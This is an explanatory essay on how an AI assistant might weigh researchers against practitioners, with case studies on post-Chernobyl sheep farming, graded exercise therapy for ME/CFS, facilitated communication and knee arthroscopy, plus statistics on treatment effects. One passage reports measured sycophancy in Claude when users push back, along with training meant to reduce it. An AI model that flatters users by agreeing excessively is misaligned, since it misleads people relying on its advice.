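# How an AI assistant should report a combined judgment when experts and practitioners disagree

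## The question and the terms it needs

Users often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions on which researchers and people with first-hand experience disagree. How an assistant should reach and word its answer is a problem for statistics and democratic theory as much as for computer science.

A woman with chronic fatigue syndrome might ask an AI assistant whether to start graded exercise therapy, which her doctor has offered her and in which the patient exercises a little more each week. She has read that researchers found the therapy safe in a clinical trial, but many people in her online patient group write that it left them much worse.

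The two sides may not contradict each other. The researchers may have measured average results among people well enough to attend a clinic, while the patients describe what happened to them individually, under therapists of varying skill. If the two do conflict, the assistant has to decide how much weight to give a few hundred carefully monitored volunteers against a much larger number of unsolicited accounts. It also has to decide whether to give her one verdict or set out both positions. Finally, it has to choose its wording carefully, because "generally safe, though some patients report problems" and "many patients report harm, though a trial found none" can rest on the same facts and lead her to opposite decisions.

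Many people ask AI assistants about their health. In a poll of 2,480 US adults in May 2026, KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, found that 29 percent use AI tools for health information or advice at least once a month, up from 17 percent in June 2024. In a Pew Research Center survey a month later, 34 percent of adults said they consult chatbots for at least one of eight specific health reasons, and 22 percent said they do so to learn about treatments (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). An earlier KFF (2026) poll, published in March, found that 58 percent of those who had asked an AI tool about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The rest, a large minority, may have relied on the assistant's answer alone.

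Health is only one of the subjects on which people ask AI assistants for advice. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users and that practical guidance is among its leading uses. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 639,000 conversations and found that roughly 6 percent asked what the person should do in their own life. Of those, 27 percent were about health and wellness. The 6 percent excludes requests for facts or general opinions, so "should I start this therapy?" would count but "is this therapy safe?" would not. These figures show how widely people use AI assistants for advice, but not how often research and experience conflict.

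### Experts and practitioners

An expert bases a claim on research or formal study, while a practitioner bases it on doing the work or living with the condition, as a nurse, farmer or patient does. Calling a patient a practitioner stretches the word a little, but managing a long illness is work that people get better at. Because the terms depend on the basis for a claim, job titles are a poor guide to which one applies. A surgeon speaks as an expert when she cites the infection rate from a randomised trial, and as a practitioner when she says that tissue with a certain feel will not hold a stitch.

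A surgeon may speak as both expert and practitioner in one sentence: "The trials favour keyhole surgery, but my own patients do better with the open operation." An assistant that treats the whole sentence as medical opinion misses the important point that the first half rests on a controlled comparison and the second on her memory of her own cases. A patient who has read every trial of a drug can also speak about those trials as an expert.

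Experiential knowledge is what a person has learned from their own practice or life rather than from studies. A commuter who has caught the same bus for ten years knows that it runs late in term time, regardless of the timetable. People seek out this kind of knowledge. KFF found that 36 percent of Americans who use social media for health information say a major reason is to learn from others with the same condition or similar experiences.

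A closely related term is lived experience. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) cites the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines it as knowledge of the world gained by taking part in ordinary events rather than from other people's accounts. Gautam and colleagues report wide agreement, especially in health, that lived experience is a form of expertise, but also a recurring complaint that it lacks scientific rigour. Both views can be right about different claims. The woman's fellow patients are the best authorities on whether they spent two weeks in bed after exercising. They are weaker authorities on whether the exercise caused it, and weaker still on what would happen to her. How reliable experience is depends on the setting, particularly on how quickly and clearly practice corrects mistakes.

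The commuter can put what she knows into words, but other knowledge is harder to explain. Someone who crochets keeps the yarn at an even tension without being able to say exactly how, and a beginner with perfect written instructions will still produce a lopsided square. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge tacit when a person uses it but cannot fully put it into words. *Improving Tacit Knowledge Acquisition* (Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues, 2025) lists crocheting, writing funny texts and detecting sarcasm among such elusive abilities. Experts have tacit knowledge too; a statistician may sense that something is wrong with a dataset long before finding the error.

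### What a combined judgment is

A combined judgment is a single conclusion, with a degree of confidence, that someone draws from several parties' views and evidence. An example with invented figures shows how it differs from related ideas. Suppose researchers in a trial found that a therapy made 2 percent of patients worse, while 50 percent of the people who answered a patient charity's survey said it had made them worse.

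A summary would only report both numbers. A vote would favor the patients, because thousands of people can answer a survey and a trial has perhaps a dozen authors. A compromise would be near the midpoint, 26 percent, which neither body of evidence supports.

Someone forming a combined judgment examines how each number was produced. People who did badly have more reason to fill in a survey, so the survey's 50 percent is probably too high for patients in general. If the trial took only people who could travel to a clinic, its 2 percent is little guide to the risk for patients who cannot leave their beds. The person might conclude with moderate confidence that, among patients like those in the trial, the therapy makes fewer than one in ten worse, and add that the risk for the severely ill is higher by an unknown amount. Neither side had made that claim, and unlike a bare summary of their positions,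 it could be wrong about the therapy.

A combined judgment also does not have to lie between the views that went into it. Suppose two independent pieces of evidence for the same claim would each justify 70 percent confidence in someone who began at even odds. Each multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise them to 49 to 9, or about 84 percent, while a compromise between the two would stay at 70 percent.

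Some disagreements have no such conclusion. It is up to the woman herself to decide whether a small chance of lasting harm is worth a fair chance of walking further, and an average of other people's preferences would not answer that question.

### Where a model's answer comes from

A doctor who wanted to form a combined judgment could read the trial, but how an assistant works is less familiar. It runs on a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes which token is likely to come next, given all the text so far. The result depends on the text the model learned from, a later stage of training, the user's words and any pages a search has fetched.

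Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. The model keeps only those numbers. An answer about exercise therapy can therefore blend a journal article, newspaper coverage and ten years of forum posts without showing what each contributed.

Many companies don't disclose what is in their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything for its model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first-stage training mix of some 6 trillion tokens, about 76 percent of it web pages and 14 percent academic documents. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 formats, including academic writing, tutorials, and a single category for discussion forums and comment sections. So training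 text includes both researchers' findings and patients' stories.

Developers largely choose the proportions by test scores. Wettig and colleagues calculated that a model would do best on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, with more academic writing and question-and-answer forums in the mix, and best on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with more tutorials. Ettinger and colleagues also tuned their mix on test results, and they repeated the web pages that their quality filter rated highest up to seven times. Neither method measures how far to trust a forum post against a trial. A view can be common in training text because the evidence favours it, but also because its holders write a great deal or write in a style that a filter scores highly.

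Many assistants can also run a search and add the pages it returns to the text the model uses to produce its answer. This lets the assistant draw on recent work and name a source. The results depend heavily on the search terms, so "graded exercise therapy trial safety" and "graded exercise therapy made me worse" are likely to return rather different pages. Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases where sources contradict each other, or where one of them contradicts what the model learned in training.

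The user's message usually gives one person's side of the story, and it can change the answer without adding any evidence. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable, in 18 percent of conversations where people pushed back and in 9 percent of those where they did not. The subject matter may explain some of that gap, since people pushed back most often in conversations about relationships, where sycophancy was already high.

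Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from text, when examples and rewards shape how it behaves. In the sequence Ettinger and colleagues used, the model first imitates sample answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practises on tasks that earn a reward. A developer can use this stage to make a model habitually hedge more, defer to official guidelines, or lay out both sides. Anthropic used it to reduce sycophancy. Its researchers created relationship scenarios, had Claude write two answers to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. On relationship questions, the next version, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, although Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop came from this training.

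Everything that arrives by these routes is a record, mostly text. Tacit knowledge therefore reaches a model only as far as someone has written it down, and Simić and colleagues point out that people have not written down everything they know. However, a transcript of someone at work can contain some know-how that the person could not have explained.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on mathematics tutoring. Their "experts" are experienced teachers, whose claim rests on practice. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o written dialogues in which a young pupil makes a mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an experienced teacher, and asked it to write out the steps the teachers seemed to follow. People who had never tutored mathematics then used those steps to write their own replies, while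 another group used steps that earlier researchers had drawn up from interviews with teachers. Each group had about ninety people, and the replies written with GPT-4o's steps came closer to the teachers' standard. GPT-4o also rated the replies, which could have biased the ratings towards advice from a model, but the team had experienced tutors rate a sample and found the same pattern with other companies' models.

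A nurse's skill at turning a frail patient in bed without hurting them leaves no transcript, unlike a tutor's written teaching. When practitioners' skill is of this kind, its absence from the training text is not evidence against them. *Tacit knowledge* also has a technical meaning in writing about AI. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies the term to rules that a model represents implicitly and that affect its behaviour. A model may well have tacit knowledge of grammar in that sense and still have none of the nurse's knowledge.

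### Deliberative democracy as a standard

The woman has to decide before the answer can be checked against the facts. One candidate for a further standard is deliberative democracy, which comes from political theory. It is the view that collective decisions are legitimate when they follow from inclusive, reasoned discussion among those affected. Philosophers such as Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen developed it in opposition to the idea that democracy is mainly about adding up votes. It is relevant here because people who organise such discussions have long had to combine expert and lay knowledge. A citizens' panel on the closure of a rural hospital needs both the epidemiologist's survival figures and the ambulance driver's knowledge of which road floods in November. Researchers have built measures of how well a discussion handles such contributions, and some can be adapted to a written answer.

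The theory fits the woman's case imperfectly. Its account of legitimacy mostly doesn't apply, because her decision is private and nobody votes on it. Its requirements for how to treat reasons apply more easily, for instance that each side's argument should appear in a form its holders would recognise. But while the driver on a citizens' panel can interrupt when someone describes the road wrongly, the researchers and patients whose views go into an assistant's answer aren't there to correct it.

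## Four disputes between researchers and practitioners

In 1986, sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, objected when government scientists made mistakes about their farms, and the scientists ignored them. In that dispute, and in the one over exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome, practitioners knew something that researchers had missed. Practitioners who were just as sincere were wrong about facilitated communication, a way of helping disabled people to type, and about a common operation on arthritic knees.

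### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor onto upland Britain. The government said at first that there was no risk to health, but on 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for what it said would be three weeks. With similar bans elsewhere in the UK, the controls covered 9,800 farms and more than 4 million sheep, according to the BBC's *Post-Chernobyl disaster sheep controls lifted on last UK farms*.

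The three weeks came from a calculation of how fast lambs excrete caesium. Nisbet (2026) explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that the concentration in their bodies halves about every 12 days. Officials had found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the legal limit was 1,000. If a lamb took in no more caesium, its level would fall to the limit in a week and by about 70 percent in three weeks.

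The scientists' arithmetic was correct, but they assumed that the lambs would stop eating caesium. They expected the soil to bind it because they had studied lowland clay soils, which hold caesium too tightly for plants to absorb. Upland soil is mostly acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up through its roots and the lambs kept eating it. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite.

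For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed Cumbrian hill farmers about the advice they received after the Chernobyl fallout. Scientists had told them to keep their lambs a little longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys. The farmers knew that this grass was scarce and had to last, and one told Wynne that the flocks would have reduced it to "a desert in days".

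Scientists also ran an experiment to see whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral, on the ground would bind the caesium. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of bentonite and compared them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers objected that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead anyway and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

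The farmers knew about sheep and grazing rather than fallout, though people often tell this as a story in which they understood the fallout better than scientists did. Researchers found the mistake about the soil when they investigated why contamination had stayed high for two years. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the problem and warned the government at the time, but that physicists' ways of thinking dominated the official advice. So the failed forecast resulted partly from a dispute among experts.

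The farmers' case was weaker on where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, the nuclear plant on the nearby coast, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same fells. One pointed out that the worst hot spots lay just where steam from the plant's cooling towers hit the hillsides. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by comparing two forms of caesium. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old material contains relatively little of it. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in a typical Sellafield sample.

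Officials presented this test as clearing Sellafield. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The official account and the farmers who blamed Sellafield for everything were therefore both wrong. The farmers doubted the officials mainly because the same people had told them first that the fallout would have no effect, and then that it would be gone in three weeks.

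By August 1990 the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had fallen by around 90 percent, but it hardly changed over the next ten years. The last controls, on eight farms in Cumbria and 327 in Wales, ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years instead of three weeks. Even then, the Food Standards Agency lifted them because it had reassessed the danger. It calculated that people who ate the most lamb from these hills would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, well below the usual reference level of 1.

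Some of the scientists did win the farmers' trust. Nisbet describes a local research institute whose staff lived in the area, spoke plainly and admitted what they did not know. The government also learned that findings from one soil may not apply to another. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (1988), the official report of Parliament, it dismissed a landowners' report on caesium for relying on a study of American silt loam, which had little relevance to upland peat.

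### Graded exercise therapy for ME/CFS

The woman deciding whether to start graded exercise therapy has most likely read about PACE, a British trial whose main results came out in 2011. It is the largest trial of the therapy for her illness, which doctors now usually call ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome).

The PACE researchers randomly assigned 641 adults with mild to moderate illness to four groups. All of them could see a specialist doctor, and three of the groups also had up to 15 sessions of a different therapy each over 36 weeks. The therapies were graded exercise; cognitive behavioural therapy, which addressed patients' fears about activity; and adaptive pacing, in which patients learned to stay within a set level of activity. After a year, patients in the exercise and cognitive therapy groups rated their fatigue and physical function better, on average, than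 those in the other two. The researchers later reported that 22 percent of the exercise group and 22 percent of the cognitive therapy group had recovered.

Patients and some academics objected that the researchers had changed their definitions of success after publishing them. In *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) applied the definitions in the original plan (the protocol) to trial data released after a freedom of information request. The table gives both sets of results after one year.

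| | Specialist care alone | Cognitive therapy | Graded exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, as published | 45% | 59% | 61% |
| Improved, by the protocol | 10% | 20% | 21% |
| Recovered, as published | 7% | 22% | 22% |
| Recovered, by the protocol | 3% | 7% | 4% |

The change to the definition of recovery is the hardest to defend. Patients rated their physical function on a scale from 0 to 100 and had to score 65 or less to join the trial. The protocol required a score of at least 85 for recovery, but the published paper required only 60. A patient could join with a score of 65, drop to 60 and still meet this criterion for recovery, although there were others.

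Three of the PACE researchers replied in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* (Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder, 2019). They said they had changed the scoring on statistical advice, with the approval of the trial's oversight committees, and before anyone analysed the data. They also said that there is no agreed definition of recovery, and that cognitive therapy and exercise had the highest recovery rates under every definition they tried. They preferred their own thresholds because the resulting rates fitted earlier research and what they saw in their clinics, so they were drawing on practical experience too.

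They had a stronger case on improvement. Someone who compares many pairs of treatments will sometimes find a difference by chance, so statisticians require stronger evidence for each comparison. Wilshire and colleagues corrected for the six comparisons in the protocol, which meant that a p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equal) had to be below 0.008. The p-values were 0.010 for exercise and 0.015 for cognitive therapy, so neither met the threshold. Sharpe and colleagues argued that only two comparisons mattered, which raises the threshold to 0.025, and both p-values are below that. With either correction, the estimate is still that about one extra patient in ten improved.

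It is less clear whether those patients were physically better, because they rated themselves and knew which treatment they were getting. Sharpe and colleagues answer that patients had found pacing at least as believable as the other therapies beforehand, yet it did worse. Wilshire and colleagues reply that the exercise and cognitive therapy manuals told patients during treatment how effective the therapy was, and the pacing manual did not. The exercise group did walk about 30 metres farther in six minutes than patients who had specialist care alone, but neither exercise nor cognitive therapy had a significant effect on fitness, days lost from work or benefit claims.

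Two and a half years after patients joined the trial, the groups no longer differed. Sharpe and colleagues say this is because many patients in the other groups had since had one of the two therapies. Wilshire and colleagues left those patients out and still found no difference, but their analysis can't settle the question because people who choose more treatment differ from people who don't.

None of this shows that exercise therapy does harm, but patients reported that it did. *The evidence base for physiotherapy in myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome* cites a summary of 11 patient surveys. Of 4,876 people who had tried graded exercise, 55 percent reported a bad outcome and 27 percent said their symptoms had eased. In another survey of 2,274 patients, 81 percent reported worse symptoms after the therapy, according to *The Draft Report by the Institute for Quality and Efficiency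 in Healthcare*, a paper by critics of the treatment.

The usual bias of voluntary surveys probably inflates these rates, but it does not easily explain why the therapies differ so much. Of 8,981 respondents who had tried pacing, only 4 percent reported a bad outcome. If aggrieved patients were just more likely to fill in surveys, pacing should have looked bad as well. Patient groups' long campaign against graded exercise may still have led more people hurt by that therapy to respond, or affected how others remembered it.

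Some researchers followed patients treated in ordinary English clinics instead of relying on volunteers from patient groups. *The Draft Report* cites one follow-up, two to five years after treatment, in which about 31 percent of patients said they were worse, and more than half of those said they were more than "a little" worse. There was no untreated group, so nobody knows how many would have got worse without treatment. *Specialist treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome/ME* reports that 28 percent of clinic patients felt much better after a year, compared with 41 percent of those who had exercise or cognitive therapy in the PACE trial.

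The trials offer some reassurance that graded exercise does not cause harm, but less than their defenders suggest. White, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, cite an analysis of all ten published trials. Patients who had graded exercise were no more likely than others to withdraw from treatment or to rate their health as worse. They were more likely to drop out of follow-up (11 percent against 7 percent). In PACE, 8 percent of the exercise group had a serious adverse event, such as a hospital stay, against 4 percent of those who had specialist care alone. These events can have any cause. Researchers count one as a reaction only if they think the treatment caused it, and serious reactions were too rare to compare between groups.

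*Exercise as treatment for adults with chronic fatigue syndrome* shows how little can be learned from that comparison. This review by Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, relied on one comparison of 319 people for serious reactions. The estimated risk with exercise therapy ranged from about a seventh of the risk without it to seven times as much. All the patients in the reviewed trials were well enough to attend as outpatients.

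Sharpe and colleagues accept that the gap between trials and surveys needs explaining. They suggest that survey respondents may differ from trial patients, or that therapists outside the trial may have pushed people too fast, in which case both sides could be right.

In 2007, England's guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), recommended graded exercise therapy for mild and moderate illness. In 2021, it told clinicians not to offer it. Three clinicians resigned from the guideline committee before the new guideline came out. NICE defines the therapy as fixed increases in activity, based on the theory that lack of fitness and avoidance of exercise keep the illness going. The doctors' magazine Pulse reported that NICE still allows a personalised, supervised exercise programme for patients who want one.

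The committee gave great weight to post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms that typically begins 12 to 48 hours after activity and can last for weeks. It marked down trials that had not required patients to have this symptom. White and colleagues, who include the leaders of PACE, object that most trial patients had it anyway. They also say the committee looked at results from long after treatment had ended and gave surveys more weight than trials when judging harm. They deny that trial therapists used fixed increases in activity, but *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* disputes this, based on the therapists' manual. Barry, Kelley and colleagues (2024) defended the guideline on the institute's behalf in *NICE guideline on ME/CFS*.

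The guideline was still in force in May 2026. NICE last reviewed it in January 2025 and found no reason to change it. However, the notice of that decision, *January 2025 surveillance of myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome*, mentions only a check of the evidence on diet.

Cochrane's review, also unchanged in September 2026, instead concludes that exercise therapy probably reduces fatigue by 3.4 points on a 33-point scale at the end of treatment, and that the risk of serious harm is uncertain. Its searches stop in May 2014. Cochrane promised an update in 2019 but later cancelled it, citing too little new research and a lack of resources (Cochrane's *Update on 'Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome'*). Its own advisory group had asked it to mark the review as out of date, and complained that Cochrane refused (Rheumatology Republic's *Cochrane cancels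 chronic fatigue review five years in*).

Newer trials have not reversed the result on fatigue. *The efficacy of exercise in patients with myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome* (Zhao, Gou and Zhang, 2026) pooled 17 trials with 1,944 patients and found that exercise reduced fatigue.

The patients were right that researchers had claimed too much about recovery, and that nobody had shown the therapy to be safe for people as ill as many of them were. But the surveys cannot establish the separate claim that the therapy does more harm than good on average among patients like those in the trials.

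### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a person who cannot speak while that person types or points to letters. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, a professor of education, brought it to the United States around 1990. Children with severe autism who had never shown any sign that they could read began to produce full sentences, schoolwork and poems.

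Facilitators were mostly teachers, therapists and parents, and many had spent hundreds of hours with the person whose hand they held. They believed they were only steadying the hand, and many said they could feel it pull towards the letters. The messages often seemed to come from someone with a distinct personality. After waiting years for a word from their child, parents read that the child loved them.

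Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) used a simple test to check who was writing, reported in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*. They chose the twelve most successful typists from an autism programme in New York State and tested them with nine facilitators. The typist and the facilitator each looked at a picture that the other could not see, and the typist then had to name the picture they had seen. The two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different.

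When the typist and the facilitator saw different pictures, the typed word never named the typist's picture. In many cases it named the facilitator's. Some answers were right when both had seen the same picture. This is why the method had looked so convincing in daily use, since a facilitator who shares someone's day usually knows what there is to say.

Supporters argued that tests made the typists anxious, and that many autistic people find it hard to name things on demand. Anxiety might well stop someone from typing "key", but it does not explain why they typed the name of a picture that only the facilitator had seen. Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham did report positive results in *Investigation of Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (1996), where some of 43 students could, after weeks of practice, pass on words that their facilitators had not been shown. Mark Mostert, reviewing the research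 in 2001, found that support for the method came mainly from studies with weaker controls. In their 2014 systematic review, *Facilitated Communication and Authorship*, Schlosser and colleagues concluded, as Wheeler's team had, that the facilitators were writing the messages.

Very few of the facilitators were faking. *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) showed how people can mistake their own answers for someone else's. The researchers asked students to rest their fingers on another person's and press a key for yes or no, according to the tiny movements they felt. The other person was working for the researchers and could not hear the questions. The students still answered easy questions correctly far more often than chance, and they gave the other person much of the credit for answers they were supplying themselves.

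The mistake could do terrible harm. In the early 1990s Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, facilitated messages in which a teenage girl appeared to accuse her family of sexual abuse. A court-ordered test, in which Boynton and the girl were shown different pictures, showed that the words were Boynton's. She gave up the method and became one of its best-known critics. The American Psychological Association declared in 1994 that there was no scientific support for facilitated communication, and in 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association told its members not to use it. Some families and schools still use it or a similar method.

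### Arthroscopic surgery for knee osteoarthritis

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage in a joint. For decades, surgeons treated painful arthritic knees with arthroscopy. Using a camera and fine instruments inserted through small cuts, they rinsed out the joint, smoothed rough cartilage and removed loose fragments. It was easy to see why this might help, and in studies without a comparison group, about half of patients said their pain had eased. By the late 1990s, American surgeons were doing more than 650,000 of these operations a year.

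Bruce Moseley, an orthopaedic surgeon in Houston, and his colleagues tested the operation by randomly assigning 180 patients to a rinse, a rinse with smoothing, or a sham (*A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, 2002). For the sham, Moseley made the usual cuts in the skin, asked for the instruments and acted out the operation, but put nothing into the joint. Neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them knew which procedure each patient had received.

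Two years later, the average pain score on a scale from 0 to 100 was 51.6 after the sham, 53.7 after the rinse and 51.4 after the full operation. Neither real operation gave more relief than the sham at any point.

Many surgeons were unconvinced, and some of their objections were reasonable. One surgeon had done every operation, nearly all the patients were male veterans, and 44 percent of eligible patients had refused to take part. Other patients, such as those whose knees caught or locked, might do better.

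Later trials answered part of this. In *A Randomized Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, Kirkley and colleagues (2008) gave 178 Canadian patients physiotherapy and medication, with or without surgery. The trial had no sham surgery, so patients' hopes could have favoured the surgical group, but after two years the groups scored almost the same. In 2022 a Cochrane team led by Denise O'Connor pooled the trials that used sham surgery for worn knees, including those with torn cartilage. After three months, real surgery had reduced pain by about 5 points more than the sham on a 100-point scale, too little for most patients to notice.

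The surgeons were right that their patients improved. *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy versus Sham Surgery for a Degenerative Meniscal Tear* (Sihvonen and colleagues, 2013) reports a Finnish trial of surgery for worn, torn cartilage in knees without osteoarthritis. More than four in five patients felt better a year after either real or sham surgery. Knee pain comes and goes, and people tend to see a surgeon when it is at its worst, so many would have improved anyway. Being looked after and expecting to get better may also have contributed.

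In 2004 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, stopped paying for the operation in patients whose only complaint was pain from osteoarthritis. In 2017 a panel of surgeons, people who had lived with the condition and others, convened by the medical journal *BMJ*, strongly recommended against it for nearly everyone with worn knees. At the time, surgeons worldwide were still doing about two million arthroscopies a year for such knees.

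### What each side was placed to see

Four selected cases cannot show how often practitioners are right. These are well known partly because someone who had good reason to know was wrong, and nobody writes about the many occasions when a nurse and a textbook agree. The cases are more useful for comparing what each side was in a position to observe.

The Cumbrian farmers could watch a fenced sheep lose condition within days, and they had seen how quickly a flock strips a valley field, so they could learn quickly from mistakes in managing their flocks. They could not see caesium in the soil or tell its source, so on those questions they relied on coincidences and the government's record. The scientists had instruments, but their knowledge of how caesium behaves came from a different kind of ground.

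The facilitators had as much experience as the farmers, and more contact with the people concerned than any researcher. This didn't help them tell who was writing, because they always knew what they expected to read and could not feel their own part in the movement. Ten more years of practice would have brought more messages and more confidence, but no evidence on that question. An outsider could settle it in an afternoon by showing the facilitator and the other person different pictures and checking which one the message described.

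The knee surgeons and the ME/CFS patients both saw a change after a treatment, and neither group could see what would have happened without it. The surgeons were wrong, but that does not show the patients are too, because the trials that contradicted the patients were weaker. Moseley's patients did not know whether they had had the operation, so their hopes could not bias the results in its favour. The PACE patients knew which therapy they were getting, and most of the benefit appeared in their own ratings. The knee trials also tested the surgeons' claim directly, on the kind of patients the surgeons operated on. No trial has done that for the people who report the worst harm from graded exercise, many of whom are too ill to travel to a clinic.

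## Finding out what the two sides disagree about

An assistant needs to know why two sides disagree before it combines their views. Averaging thermometer readings of 18 and 22 degrees gives a sensible estimate of a room's temperature if both thermometers are in the room, but not if one is in the garden. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, similarly advise that before merging experts' judgments, a decision-maker should "think seriously about the reasons underlying their disagreement."

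Researchers and practitioners can disagree for at least eight reasons:

- Different questions or outcomes: a trial shows that a drug prevents strokes, and patients complain that it makes them tired.
- An average against particular cases: a diet makes no difference to average weight in a trial, and one man who tried it lost ten kilos.
- Different measurements: a sleep laboratory records seven hours of sleep from brain activity, and the patient reports four.
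- Evidence one side lacks: night nurses see patients become confused after midnight, when no researcher is on the ward.
- Outdated evidence: a textbook recommends a dose that the manufacturer has since halved, and pharmacists already use the new one.
- Different values: a doctor and a patient agree that chemotherapy would add two months of life and cause severe nausea, but disagree about whether it is worth it.
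- Interests: a clinic that sells a therapy reports better results than independent researchers find.
- Plain error: a patient blames a new tablet for a rash that came from a new soap.

How an assistant should respond depends on why the two sides disagree. If they are answering different questions, the assistant can answer each one separately. If the cause is outdated evidence or an error, it can drop the evidence or correct the error. More evidence will not settle a difference in values, even where both sides agree on which considerations matter (political theorists call such agreement meta-consensus). Interests are harder to handle. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* counts company payments, and scientists' habit of defending their own theories no matter what, among the indefensible reasons for disagreement. But people with something to gain are often right, so an interest is only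 a reason to check a claim more carefully.

Differences in measurement are easy to miss when both sides use the same word. *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity* reviews muscle problems in people who take statins, which lower cholesterol. Estimates for the most common category range from 1.5 to 26 percent, partly because studies define it differently, while the rarest affects two in a million users a year. A patient with sore legs and a researcher who counts only severe cases could disagree about how common "muscle side effects" are without realizing that they mean different things.

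### An average against particular cases

Regulators ask how well a treatment works on average, while a doctor asks what will work for one patient, as *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* points out. The two answers can differ completely. Suppose a treatment improves 30 percent of people by 10 points on some scale of health, worsens 30 percent by 10 points and leaves 40 percent unchanged. Its average effect is

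0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.

If a treatment helps half of patients and harms the other half equally, a researcher who says that it has no average effect is right, and so is a patient who says that it harmed her. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* points out that a bigger trial would only measure the zero average more precisely, and that a subgroup analysis may miss the two groups too.

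Doctors raised a similar objection when the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane first argued that trials should guide treatment. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* accepts that a trial's overall result can differ from the best choice for one patient. It proposes studying how effects vary between patients rather than falling back on clinicians' opinions. Claims that effects vary also need evidence. According to *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials*, antidepressants improve scores on a standard depression scale by only about two points on average, less than the three to seven thought to matter to patients. That average doesn't show whether some patients benefit much more, though people often assume they do.

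Whether a trial would reveal the harm in the example depends on what happens to people without the treatment. If untreated people stay as they are, 30 percent of the treated group gets worse and nobody in the comparison group does, so counting the people who got worse reveals the harm even though the averages match. But if the illness fluctuates, many people in both groups will get worse. Suppose untreated people's scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points. If the treatment harms and helps people regardless of how they would otherwise have done, it raises the standard deviation only to √(20² + 60), or about 21.4, and that increase is easy to overlook.

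Even a perfect trial usually cannot count the people a treatment harms, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows how much a trial can reveal when each person does either well or badly. Let p₀ be the share who do well without the treatment and p₁ the share who do well with it. The share harmed, meaning those who would do well without the treatment but badly with it, is at least p₀ − p₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. If p₀ and p₁ are both one half, the treatment might harm nobody, or it might harm half the people and help the other half.

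Facts about the patients can narrow this range. Suppose half of them are young and half are old. If 90 percent of the young and 10 percent of the old do well, with or without the treatment, it harms at most 10 percent of patients. If the treatment instead raises the share doing well from 30 to 70 percent among the young and lowers it from 70 to 30 percent among the old, it harms at least 20 percent of all patients. In both cases, the overall share doing well is 50 percent with or without the treatment, so a report of the overall result would be the same. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, dividing patients into at most four well-chosen groups gives the narrowest possible range.

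### Telling harm from coincidence

Someone who got worse after a treatment might have got worse anyway. She might also have felt worse because she expected to, which doctors call the nocebo effect. One good test is to switch between the treatment and a placebo several times without telling her which she is getting.

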